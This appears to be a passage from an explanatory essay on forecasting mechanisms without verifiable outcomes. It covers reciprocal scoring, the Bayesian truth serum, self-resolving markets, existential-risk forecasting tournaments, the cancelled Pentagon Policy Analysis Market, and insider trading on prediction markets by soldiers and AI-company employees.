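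The rule rewards honesty only if forecasters expect the other team to reach the same answer they did. A forecaster whose own estimate is 20% but who expects the other team to say 2% should report 2%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters rewarded for matching one another could also agree on an answer that takes less work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and reach 500 million. Once they settle on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does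 the modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they can win only by saying 500 million.

A forecaster may also know something the other team doesn't, and would then earn more by ignoring it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that nobody finds it. But the team's median forecast will barely move unless the person who finds the article persuades many of the others.

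### Testing reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by forecasting accurately, another by matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win $100 only by luck.

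The typical participant was almost equally accurate in the first two groups, with median error scores of −0.53 and −0.52, and less accurate in the control group, at −0.34. (Lower is better, and one unit is the standard deviation of the control group's scores.) When the researchers assessed each person's full range of forecasts, the group scored against real outcomes did slightly better than the reciprocal scoring group, a statistically significant difference.

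Lehmann calls the results very promising but notes that these participants were predicting people they probably thought better informed than themselves. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other might behave differently, and experienced forecasters might be better at colluding.

A second study used two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters in August 2020. They predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two combinations of them. A conditional market on a mask mandate would have mixed the mandate's effect with the effect of the bad news that might prompt it. The organisers of this study could tell forecasters to assume that the mandate began at once and nothing else changed, because they could pay them whether or not the mandate happened.

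The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the weak effect of banning only large gatherings, but gave little support to the forecasters' first choice among single policies, a three-week stay-at-home order. The forecasters also underestimated deaths from the pandemic. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but about 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

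Afterwards, 12 of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though the differences were small.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Other methods use the fact that people's own views affect what they expect others to think. Suppose an organiser asks a large group of experts whether AI has more than a 5% chance of causing extinction this century. Before studying the evidence, they all agree that it is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong evidence would persuade 60% of them to answer "yes", and weak evidence would persuade 20%.

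If an expert finds the evidence persuasive, they now think there is a 75% chance that it is strong, so they expect half of the others to say "yes". An unpersuaded expert thinks the chance is one in three and expects a third of the others to say "yes".

In peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, the organiser converts each expert's answer into a forecast of whether a randomly chosen colleague will say "yes". For example, "yes" might become a 50% forecast and "no" a 33% forecast. The organiser then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Each expert does best by answering honestly, because the honest answer produces the forecast that matches what they expect. But the organiser has to know what the experts believed at the start and how they would respond to evidence.

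The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, avoids that by asking a second question. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The answer then earns:

score = ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean. The score is positive if an answer is more common than people predicted and negative if it is less common. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. In the example, strong evidence leads 60% to say "yes" against an average prediction of 42.5%, so "yes" earns ln(0.6/0.425), or 0.34. The other scores follow in the same way:

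| Answer | Score if the evidence is strong | Score if it is weak | Average expected by a persuaded expert | Average expected by an unpersuaded expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| "No" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert expect to earn more by telling the truth. A minority answer can win if people underestimated how common it was.

The calculation assumes that everyone else is honest, that the group is large, and that the experts started from the same beliefs. The last assumption is hard to accept for AI, where people disagreed before they saw any evidence. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, and it can produce strange scores when those answers are numbers. In a study of energy forecasts that Lehmann reviews, experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 26–50% would have earned a negative score, while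 those who predicted a smaller or larger rise would have earned high positive scores.

The formula is also difficult to explain, so most researchers tell people only that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings. People who only said what they would donate claimed 77%, but those who had also heard that honesty paid claimed 47%. However, this mainly tests whether people trust the announcement, which may be false, since honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold.

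### A market that settles on its last report

Ordinary traders often make money by predicting where a price will go. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays them for this without ever settling on an event:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier report, and report a probability of their own.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
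3. The last few traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns money if their report moved the market towards the last report, and loses money if it moved the market away.

If q₀ is the report before a trader's own, q is the trader's report and r is the last one, the payment is:

payment = r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose the market stands at 10% when a trader arrives, and each unit in the formula is worth $100:

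| Trader's report | Payment if the last report is 10% | Payment if the last report is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | −$3.67 | $12.55 |
| 30% | −$11.63 | $15.37 |

A trader who thinks that 10% and 30% are equally likely expects to earn $4.44 by reporting 20%, $1.87 by reporting 30% and nothing by leaving the market alone. As in reciprocal scoring, the best report is the average of what the trader expects.

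The last trader makes a good judge because they have seen everyone else's reports. But an earlier trader could try to mislead them by exaggerating, since the formula pays more when both traders are nearly certain. Giving the last few traders a flat fee instead protects against this by putting several other people between any scored trader and the judge. If each adds independent information, a single exaggeration has little effect on the judge's report. With a 1% chance of stopping after each report and flat fees for the last ten traders, the market has 100 traders on average, and each has about a 10% chance of receiving the flat fee.

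Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then each trader's best strategy if the others are honest too. They assume that traders are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same beliefs, and each have information that changes those beliefs by more than a minimum amount. They also assume that, once the truth is known, one trader's information doesn't help to predict another's. AI researchers who have read the same papers violate this last condition.

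They say their design still needs experiments. Lehmann describes two tests of simpler markets that settle at their own closing price. In one, these markets were as accurate as ordinary ones at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but many participants failed a comprehension check and may not have understood the difference between the two kinds of market. In the other, which had 78 participants, these markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

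Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, explain why honest probabilities may not be enough. Suppose one of three equally likely explanations must be true. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so each honestly gives the first a 50% chance, although their combined evidence proves it. If they see only each other's numbers, they may wrongly think they have the same evidence and stay at 50%. Osipov and Osipov therefore propose adding a chat to a self-resolving market, so that traders can profit by publishing evidence that moves the price.

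### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposed using reciprocal scoring for questions about humanity's survival. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried it with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast dozens of risks and trends, first alone and then in teams, and the institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments.

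For questions about the years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score depended on those predictions, so participants had less reason to shade their own forecasts towards the crowd, but no direct financial reason to think hard about them either. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
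|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| A catastrophe from any cause that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people in either group changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when decades would pass before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. Several participants gave more ordinary explanations, including slow comment threads and hastily written notes. One often waited more than a week for a reply.

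The experts were not a random sample. About 42% had attended an effective-altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and half the experts dropped out. Different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive explain only part of the gap. When participants in a follow-up survey assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, but the AI experts' median was 6%.

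Participants who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates for every risk. This might be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting other people are also good at predicting events. But the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them have spent years discussing forecasts together. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, but this doesn't show that they misjudged AI.

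By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results with the forecasts:

- Both groups underestimated AI. Across four measures of progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal that Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.
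- Both groups overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air.
- Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant did worse than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change.
- Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

The most accurate forecasters didn't clearly favour one side, so their accuracy isn't a reason to trust either side's view of extinction. This also weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of people with high reciprocal scores.

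### When a shared mistake pays

The Olympiad question shows what can go wrong when forecasters judge each other. Suppose one forecaster had matched the superforecasters' 2.3% and another had said 50%. Under the two rules, for a prize of $1, they would have earned:

| Forecast of a gold medal | Payment based on the outcome | Payment based on the superforecasters' 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 4.5 cents | $1 |
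| 50% | 75 cents | 77.2 cents |

One surprising result doesn't prove that 50% was the better forecast. But the payments in the last column would have been the same if AI had failed completely, so forecasters paid this way would never have learned that their group was too sceptical.

The usual defence of rewarding forecasters for matching the group is that skilled people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. In one model by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, each forecaster's research leads to a number that is too high or too low by chance but right on average. Forecasters who want to match the group then do best by reporting what their own research found. If everyone relies on the same flawed argument, however, their numbers will cluster just as closely around the wrong value, and they will earn just as much.

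A well-known number can have the same effect without anyone doing research. One reader of the tournament report noticed that its background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. A forecaster trying to guess other people's answers could have started from that number. The public's answers depend even more on how the question is presented. In a separate survey, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds and gave different examples.

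Some designs make it less profitable for people to agree without thinking. In a self-resolving market, traders earn only the flat fees if they all repeat the opening number. Other designs ask many questions and reward only agreement that people could not have reached by always giving the same answer, so honesty pays best if everyone else is honest. One such design needs more than 20 questions if each has ten possible answers.

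These designs deal with laziness and collusion better than with honest mistakes. Lehmann notes that no rule of this kind can make honesty the best choice regardless of what others do, because each person's reward depends on the others. When researchers ran a simple peer-prediction game with online workers in 2014, the workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while workers on a fixed wage were more truthful. This was a harsh test, because the game made cheating unusually easy and honesty took no effort. Still, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend these methods yet.

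Another approach, choice-matching, links a question nobody can check to one that can be checked soon. People who give the same answer to the uncheckable question form a group, and each member's pay depends partly on how well the group forecasts the checkable one. Someone who expects extinction by 2100 might therefore want to say so, if others who expect it make similar predictions to theirs about AI in 2030.

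Like a contract on a warning sign, this works only if people who disagree about extinction also disagree about the nearer question. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. With that much agreement, a worried forecaster would earn about the same in either group and have little financial reason to choose the one that matches their real view.

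### Payment without a losing side

Under reciprocal scoring, a sponsor pays both the worried person and the sceptic, whereas in a bet they stake money against each other. If one participant in the tournament had put AI extinction at 20% and another had put it at 0.01%, both would still have earned a perfect reciprocal score on that question by correctly predicting the medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

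That payment depends only on whether they were right about other people's beliefs. The sceptic would owe nothing if an AI disaster killed a tenth of humanity in 2040, and the worried participant would owe nothing if AI turned out to be harmless. Greg Colbourn, by contrast, must pay €20,000 in January 2028 if he is wrong.

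## The Pentagon's cancelled market and the fear of profiting from harm

Unlike a forecaster who earns money by predicting other people's answers, someone who holds "Yes" in an event contract on a disaster profits if the disaster happens, and might be tempted to help cause it. In July 2003 two US senators raised this fear about a small Pentagon research project, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Any exchange that listed contracts on AI disasters would face the same objection.

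### What the Policy Analysis Market was

Hanson, who helped design the market, recounts its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. In 2000 an official at the National Science Foundation persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, to fund work on prediction markets from 2001. Such markets had predicted elections and printer sales well, and DARPA wanted to know whether they would work on questions it cared about. Two small firms won grants that December. One of them, Net Exchange, later built the Policy Analysis Market with Hanson and other economists.

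The team wanted to forecast instability around the world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price to judge what had happened in each country, so they had to narrow the plan to eight countries in the Middle East: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Traders would forecast each country's military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement for each quarter of the year. They would also forecast a few wider figures, including US economic output, American military casualties and deaths from terrorism. *The Policy Analysis Market*, a short description by Polk, Hanson and colleagues from June 2003, also mentions contracts on special events, which traders would nominate and the operators would approve or reject.

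The designers most wanted people to trade on combinations of events. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduces an example from the market's website, which gave these prices for contracts paying $1:

| | Iraqi regime survives a month of war | Iraqi regime does not survive it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | 30 cents | 5 cents | 35 cents |
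| Jordan's monarchy survives | 20 cents | 45 cents | 65 cents |
| Total | 50 cents | 50 cents | $1 |

If the Iraqi regime lasts the month, the monarchy has a 30/50, or 60%, chance of falling. If it doesn't, the chance is 5/50, or 10%. An expert on Jordan who thought 60% too high could trade on that number alone, without having any view about how the war would go. (As with other conditional prices, the gap between 60% and 10% need not be the effect of the war.)

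Eight yes-or-no events have 256 possible combined outcomes, so a market on all the combinations has 255 independent prices, and most would have nobody trading at any given moment. Because of this, about a dozen students trading for real money in an early simulation made only about a dozen trades over several days. Hanson calls the result "a serious failure".

The team then tried an automated market maker, Hanson's remedy for markets with too few traders. In laboratory experiments comparing it with other mechanisms, six traders set 255 independent prices in five minutes, and the market maker's prices were the most accurate. Polk and colleagues add that both combination designs they tested did better than a conventional market that handled one event at a time. These results were encouraging for the software, but the experimenters had given the students the information to trade on, so the tests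 could not show whether people trading over the internet knew anything useful about Jordan.

A market maker of this kind loses money on average to better-informed traders. The team set aside $50,000 for those losses, so it capped individual bets at a few tens of dollars. Trading was to start on 1 September 2003 with 100 testers, each given $100 to trade with, and to open to the public on 1 January 2004. The designers hoped to attract 10,000 traders eventually.

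### Two days in July

The market was part of FutureMAP, a DARPA programme in an office run by John Poindexter, a retired admiral. That office was already in trouble over Total Information Awareness, a plan to search commercial databases for signs of terrorism, and the Senate had voted to cut off its funding. In May, DARPA had given Congress the example of using FutureMAP to predict a biological attack on Israel. Then Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, put a sample trading screen faintly in the background of the market's website. To make it colourful, he included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea.

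Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference on 28 July. Mark (2003), in *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*, quotes their letter to Poindexter, which called the project a set of "terrorism betting parlors" and "as wasteful as it is repugnant". Dorgan spoke of a "fantasy league terror game". The senators pointed out that traders would need only a username and password, and that DARPA had promised not to learn who they were. A terrorist might therefore bet on an attack and profit from it, or place false bets to mislead American intelligence. The next morning Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, announced that the Pentagon had agreed to stop. By 31 July news agencies were reporting that Poindexter would resign.

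Hanson says the senators' central charge was false, because nobody planned to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. He writes that in the day between the accusation and the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked the team whether the charge was true or whether the offending parts could be dropped. He also says DARPA didn't defend the project. Looney agrees that assassinations were not on the official list of likely contracts.

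Wyden and Dorgan misdescribed the market that was about to open, but anyone who had read DARPA's descriptions and looked at the website could have made the same mistake. *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), DARPA's release ending the programme, describes the programme's purpose as using markets to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". In the designers' own paper, the contracts included deaths from terrorism and traders could propose special events, so an attack contract was at least possible.

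DARPA gave more practical reasons than the senators did. Its director was unsure whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate the market.

Newspapers were scathing. *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* lists headlines such as the Chicago Sun-Times's "Harebrained Defense mission aborted in the nick of time" on 30 July. The next day, the economist Hal Varian published "A Good Idea With Bad Press", while Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote "Terrorism: There's No Futures in It".

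Hanson later had independent raters score 396 pieces of coverage on a seven-point scale from hostile to favourable. Econlib (2005) reports that pieces tended to be more favourable if they were longer, appeared later, ran as news rather than opinion, came from a more prestigious publication or mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge. Hanson concluded that the better-informed press liked the idea. One reader of the Econlib post suggested instead that later pieces were more favourable because people need a while to think of a rationale for a bad idea. Hanson was studying the reception of his own project, though the independent raters offer some protection against bias.

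Another reader doubted that the market could have opened on schedule. The website had five static pages, and the reader saw no sign of arrangements for holding deposits, settling disputes or preventing money laundering. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software and was a month away from its first 100 users.

### Whether the winnings could pay for an attack

The senators' most serious charge was that someone could buy contracts on a violent act and then commit it. Suppose a contract on an attack costs q dollars and pays $1, and the exchange lets each trader stake up to S dollars. A trader who stakes the maximum gets S/q contracts, so if the attack happens they make:

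profit = S × (1 − q) / q

At a price of 5 cents, that is 19 times the stake. For the cost of an attack, the best-known figure comes from the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, which estimated that the plotters of 11 September 2001 spent $400,000–500,000. Here is what an attacker would need to recover the lower sum:

| Largest stake per account | Profit per account at 5 cents | Accounts needed to make $400,000 |
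|---|---|---|
| $30 | $570 | 702 |
| $100 | $1,900 | 211 |
| No limit | 19 times the stake | One, with a stake of about $21,000 |

The calculation overstates the attacker's profit, because buying so many contracts would push up the price. In the planned trial, the testers would have had $10,000 between them and the market maker $50,000, so an attacker who won every dollar would have made less than $60,000, far short of $400,000. A bank would also have known who held each account, which would have made it hard for one person to open 702 of them.

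Small betting limits therefore answer the charge against the Policy Analysis Market as its designers planned it. They are a weaker answer for crimes that cost little to commit, because a lone gunman spends far less than the September 11 plotters did, and someone who already intends to attack doesn't need the winnings to cover the whole cost. But few people who were not already willing to kill would do so for $570.

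Looney adds that terrorists who want to profit have always had better opportunities. US share prices fell by 4.9% after the 2001 attack, so a trader who had bet $10 million on a fall would have made about $490,000. At the time, many people suspected that somebody had bet against airline and hotel shares in this way.

The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that investigators had found no evidence that anyone used advance knowledge of the attacks to profit from trading. One trade that had looked alarming took place on 6 September 2001, when a single American institution bought 95% of the options that would pay if United Airlines shares fell. But the institution had no conceivable tie to al-Qaeda, and it bought 115,000 shares in American Airlines as part of the same strategy. The standard example of profiting from terrorism was a false alarm. We can infer little from it about what a greedier group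 might do, because al-Qaeda did not attack for money and a large trade could have exposed the plot.

### Soldiers betting on their own operations

Exchanges now accept far larger stakes than the Pentagon's designers had planned, and people with advance knowledge of violence appear to have used them. The best-documented case is that of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier who helped plan and carry out the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Van Dyke opened a Polymarket account about a week before the capture and made around 13 bets, all on "Yes", in contracts such as whether Maduro would be out of power, or US forces would be in Venezuela, by the end of January. He allegedly staked $33,034 and made $409,881.

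Prosecutors charged the soldier with commodities fraud, wire fraud and other offences. The wire fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and each of the others up to 10. He pleaded not guilty on 28 April (PBS NewsHour, *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel*, 2026), and his trial was due to begin on 7 December (Cohen, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, 2026).

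The alleged profit is about what the 2001 attack cost to carry out. Looney's point about small stakes was sound for a market with a limit of $30 or $100, but it does not apply to an exchange where a newcomer can make $400,000 in a week.

Other cases are less far advanced:

- NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from August, says federal authorities were preparing charges against a US service member suspected of making over $1 million from bets on American action against Iran and Venezuela.
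- Israeli authorities arrested an air force officer over bets on strikes in Iran and Yemen. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* recalls a similar case in May, in which another officer claimed that the entire air force was gambling. The second officer, a major, was expected to face a charge of breach of trust, according to The Yeshiva World's *BETTING SCANDAL* (2026).
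- CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) reports a private firm's analysis of accounts that won 98% of their bets on the Iran war. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove who owned the accounts or what they knew.

In all of these cases, people are accused or suspected of trading on what they knew. Nobody has accused the soldiers of the much more serious act of starting or changing an operation to win a bet. But a bet based on inside knowledge can also give the bettor an incentive to influence the operation. Several of Van Dyke's contracts would have paid nothing if the raid had been delayed until February. A planner with that kind of position has a reason, unknown to colleagues, to argue against delay even if the weather is bad or the intelligence is weak.

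### Prices that an enemy can read

Both sides can see a public price. If traders expect an attack on one port, the defenders can move their guards there and the attackers can choose another port. A market can also warn the target of an American attack. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found a major spike in bets on the war an hour before the first US strikes. An Iranian officer watching the market would have had a warning, though only an hour ahead, and the jump in trading could also have come from a rumour.

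The Pentagon's market was meant to reveal what people in the Middle East knew about coming violence. A market that does this well will also reveal what Americans know, which is awkward for both sides of the 2003 argument.

Hanson later wrote a paper defending markets on the methods and targets of terrorist attacks, an idea close to the one the senators had attacked. *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005) summarises and criticises that paper. Hanson argued that prices could be useful even if they only separated one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million risks, because defenders cannot guard everything. As safeguards, he proposed hiding some prices for a time so that attackers could not use them, and reducing traders' anonymity so that the authorities could trace anyone who profited from an attack.

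Peter, who invests for a living, thought hiding prices would be harder than it sounds. An exchange would also have to hide how each trade changed a trader's available cash, because the trader could otherwise work out the price. People are reluctant to trade when they don't know how much money they have left. Many contracts would cover months, so a rule that hid prices only for attacks expected within a week would be hard to apply to them.

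Risks as small as one in a thousand would also be hard to detect from prices, because traders forgo interest on the money they stake. At 4% a year, that lost interest keeps the price of "Yes" on a three-month contract at about 1 cent, ten times what a one-in-a-thousand risk is worth. A target with that risk would look the same as one with a one-in-a-million risk unless the exchange paid interest or a market maker took the other side.

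Reducing anonymity also has a drawback. Polk and colleagues had promised anonymity because they thought many of the traders they most wanted would insist on it. A Jordanian official with doubts about the monarchy, for example, would not share them under a real name. They chose to let only a bank know the traders' names, which was a sensible compromise if investigators could obtain the names after an attack. Peter wondered whether anonymity makes prices more informative, and knew of no evidence either way.

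### False bets and self-defeating prices

Wyden and Dorgan also feared that an enemy would lose money on purpose to mislead defenders. A group planning to attack a port could buy contracts on an airport, and the defenders might move their guards to the wrong place. Economists usually reply that other traders can profit by betting against a false bet. If the airport contract is worth 2 cents and somebody has pushed it to 10, traders can sell at 10 and expect to make 8 cents per contract, and their selling brings the price back down.

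That reply assumes that other traders know the contract is worth 2 cents. Thousands of people have seen the polls before an election, but the plotters may be the only people who know anything about a secret plot, so an outsider who sees the price jump has to consider that the buyer is an informer. The danger is greatest in a thin market, and Polk and colleagues expected theirs to be thin even with 10,000 traders. People do push prices when something else depends on them, as the holders of the second Polymarket contract on the return of Jesus reportedly did. Influencing where an army posts its guards would be a stronger motive than a few thousand dollars.

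Prices can mislead even when nobody intends them to. Looney compares two space shuttle disasters. After Challenger broke up in 1986, Morton Thiokol's shares fell more than those of the other main contractors, months before an official panel traced the accident to a part that Thiokol had made. After Columbia was lost in 2003, shares in the company that had taken over Thiokol's rocket business fell by almost the same amount, about 11.7%. But this time the suspected cause was foam from a fuel tank made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares fell only about 3%. Investors had probably remembered the first accident and assumed the second was like it.

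DARPA also questioned whether people would keep trading once the authorities acted on the prices. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of happening if the authorities do nothing and a 4% chance if they intervene, and they intervene whenever the price reaches 10 cents. At 9 cents they do nothing, so "Yes" is worth 40 cents and traders buy it. At 11 cents they intervene, so "Yes" is worth 4 cents and traders sell it. The price therefore hovers around 10 cents. It would also hover there if the chance of an attack were 20% without intervention and 2% with it.

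Observers would learn that the danger was above the threshold but not how far above. Someone who had discovered the plot could lose money because the warning prevented the attack. An exchange could pay "Yes" holders for foiled attacks too, but it would need a judge who could tell a real plot from a boast. A contract on an AI disaster would have the same flaw if the company concerned shut down a system whenever the price rose.

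### Whether trading on deaths is wrong in itself

Many people who objected in 2003 thought it ghoulish to make money from deaths, however accurate the market's prices were and whatever incentives it created. Looney treats this criticism as somewhat unfair because the market would mostly have covered economies and governments, but the objection would still apply to the few bets on deaths.

A more direct reply is that if a market price helped prevent an attack, the people it saved might reasonably care more about being alive than about good taste. This reply is only as strong as the evidence that prices would help. It also depends on governments using them, and one reader of Econlib's post thought that if the public distrusted the market, it would distrust the forecasts too, so officials would ignore them.

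Another reader thought such contracts could replace the terrorism coverage that insurers withdrew after September 2001. If a contract paid $10 whenever an attack caused over $100 million in damage, a company with $100 million in assets could protect itself from ruin by buying ten million contracts. The contracts would then serve the same purpose as insurance on a factory, which nobody finds ghoulish. A third reader pointed out that if no insurer will take on $100 million of terrorism risk, nobody is likely to sell ten million contracts either.

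The comparison with insurance helps show what people dislike. The factory's owner collects only after losing something, and would usually rather have the factory. A stranger who buys the same contract loses nothing in the bombing and profits from it. The stranger need not want it to happen, as Martin Rees showed when he bet on a million casualties from biotechnology and hoped to lose. But Rees had staked $400, and the winnings were going to charity. Some of the people who bet on military decisions and outcomes on Polymarket in 2026 will have hoped for a war they would otherwise have dreaded. According to CBS News, such bets had passed $1 billion for the year by the middle of May.

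Giving winnings to charity, as Long Bets does, or keeping stakes small would address much of this concern, because neither leaves a bettor much richer for the disaster. Someone who thinks betting itself disrespects the dead would still object, however accurate the forecasts were. The Pentagon's market also had a problem that a private exchange doesn't, because its market maker was designed to lose public money to whoever knew most about coming violence, and that could have included the people planning it.

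### Insiders at AI companies

A contract on human extinction gives nobody a financial reason to cause it, because nobody could collect. Contracts on partial catastrophes and warning signs can pay out, so they can create that incentive. Staff at AI companies will often be the first to know about such events, and some staff can make them more or less likely.

Staff have already traded on more ordinary inside knowledge. OpenAI fired an employee who, according to its executive Fidji Simo, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Simo's message from a February 2026 WIRED report. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

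Prosecutors allege that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, used an internal Google tool to find confidential data and bet on it through a Polymarket account called "AlphaRaccoon". He risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made a profit of about $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. He faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the case.

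Outsiders have found other trades that look well informed. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, describes earlier winnings by the account in the Google case. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) and The Information describe bets on OpenAI:

| Event | Trades | Evidence of an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Launch window of Google's Gemini 3.0 | One account made over $150,000 | Prosecutors say a Google engineer ran the account |
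| Launch of OpenAI's web browser | 13 new accounts staked $309,000 | Timing only |
| Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI | One new account made over $16,000 | Timing only |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Four accounts made over $13,000 together | Timing only |

A data firm flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events across 60 accounts, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Some of these will have been lucky bets, since anyone who searches thousands of accounts for remarkable winners will find a few. When Semafor asked more than 100 businesses in early 2026, few had explicit rules on prediction markets, though OpenAI had recently adopted a ban.

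None of these bets concerned a disaster, but the same people would hear early about a dangerous incident. Suppose an exchange had listed a contract in 2026 on whether AI agents would break into another organisation's computers. OpenAI staff who learned of the Hugging Face break-in before the public did could have bought "Yes" cheaply. Their trades would have made the price jump, which would have warned outsiders. Hanson would welcome such trades because he wants insiders to reveal what they know, but an employer would fire the trader and a prosecutor might bring charges. If this enforcement works, the price of a catastrophe contract will reflect little that the public doesn't already know. Otherwise, ordinary traders will lose to insiders and may stop trading.

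The insider's power over the outcome is more worrying. Stake limits deter terrorists by keeping the winnings below the cost of an attack, but an engineer can skip a test or report a fault late without spending anything, and may never be caught.

Engineers do usually have something to lose. An engineer who owns $2 million of the company's shares would lose $400,000 if a serious AI incident cut their value by a fifth, which is a good reason to be careful. But the engineer could offset that loss by buying 400,000 contracts on such an incident at 5 cents each, for $20,000. If the incident happened, the contracts would pay $400,000. The engineer would be $20,000 poorer whether it happened or not, and would no longer have any financial reason to prevent it. With 800,000 contracts, the engineer would come out $360,000 ahead if it happened.

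A limit of $100 per person would stop this, since $100 would buy only 2,000 contracts. A ban on trading by staff would also stop it, if the exchange checked identities and the staff did not use their relatives' accounts. But a limit low enough to be safe would also give honest traders less reason to study the subject, which would make the price less accurate.

Every "Yes" contract has a matching "No" contract, whose holder gains if the incident never happens. Most of these holders would be strangers who can't do anything about OpenAI's controls. A reader of Econlib's post preferred bonds that pay a fixed sum only once a stated social goal has been reached, which direct the reward to people who can act. An AI company could borrow the idea and pay its safety staff partly in "No" contracts. An engineer with 100,000 of them would receive $100,000 if the deadline passed without a serious incident,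 and so would have equally good reasons to prevent an incident and to hide one.

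## Which catastrophe contracts the law allows

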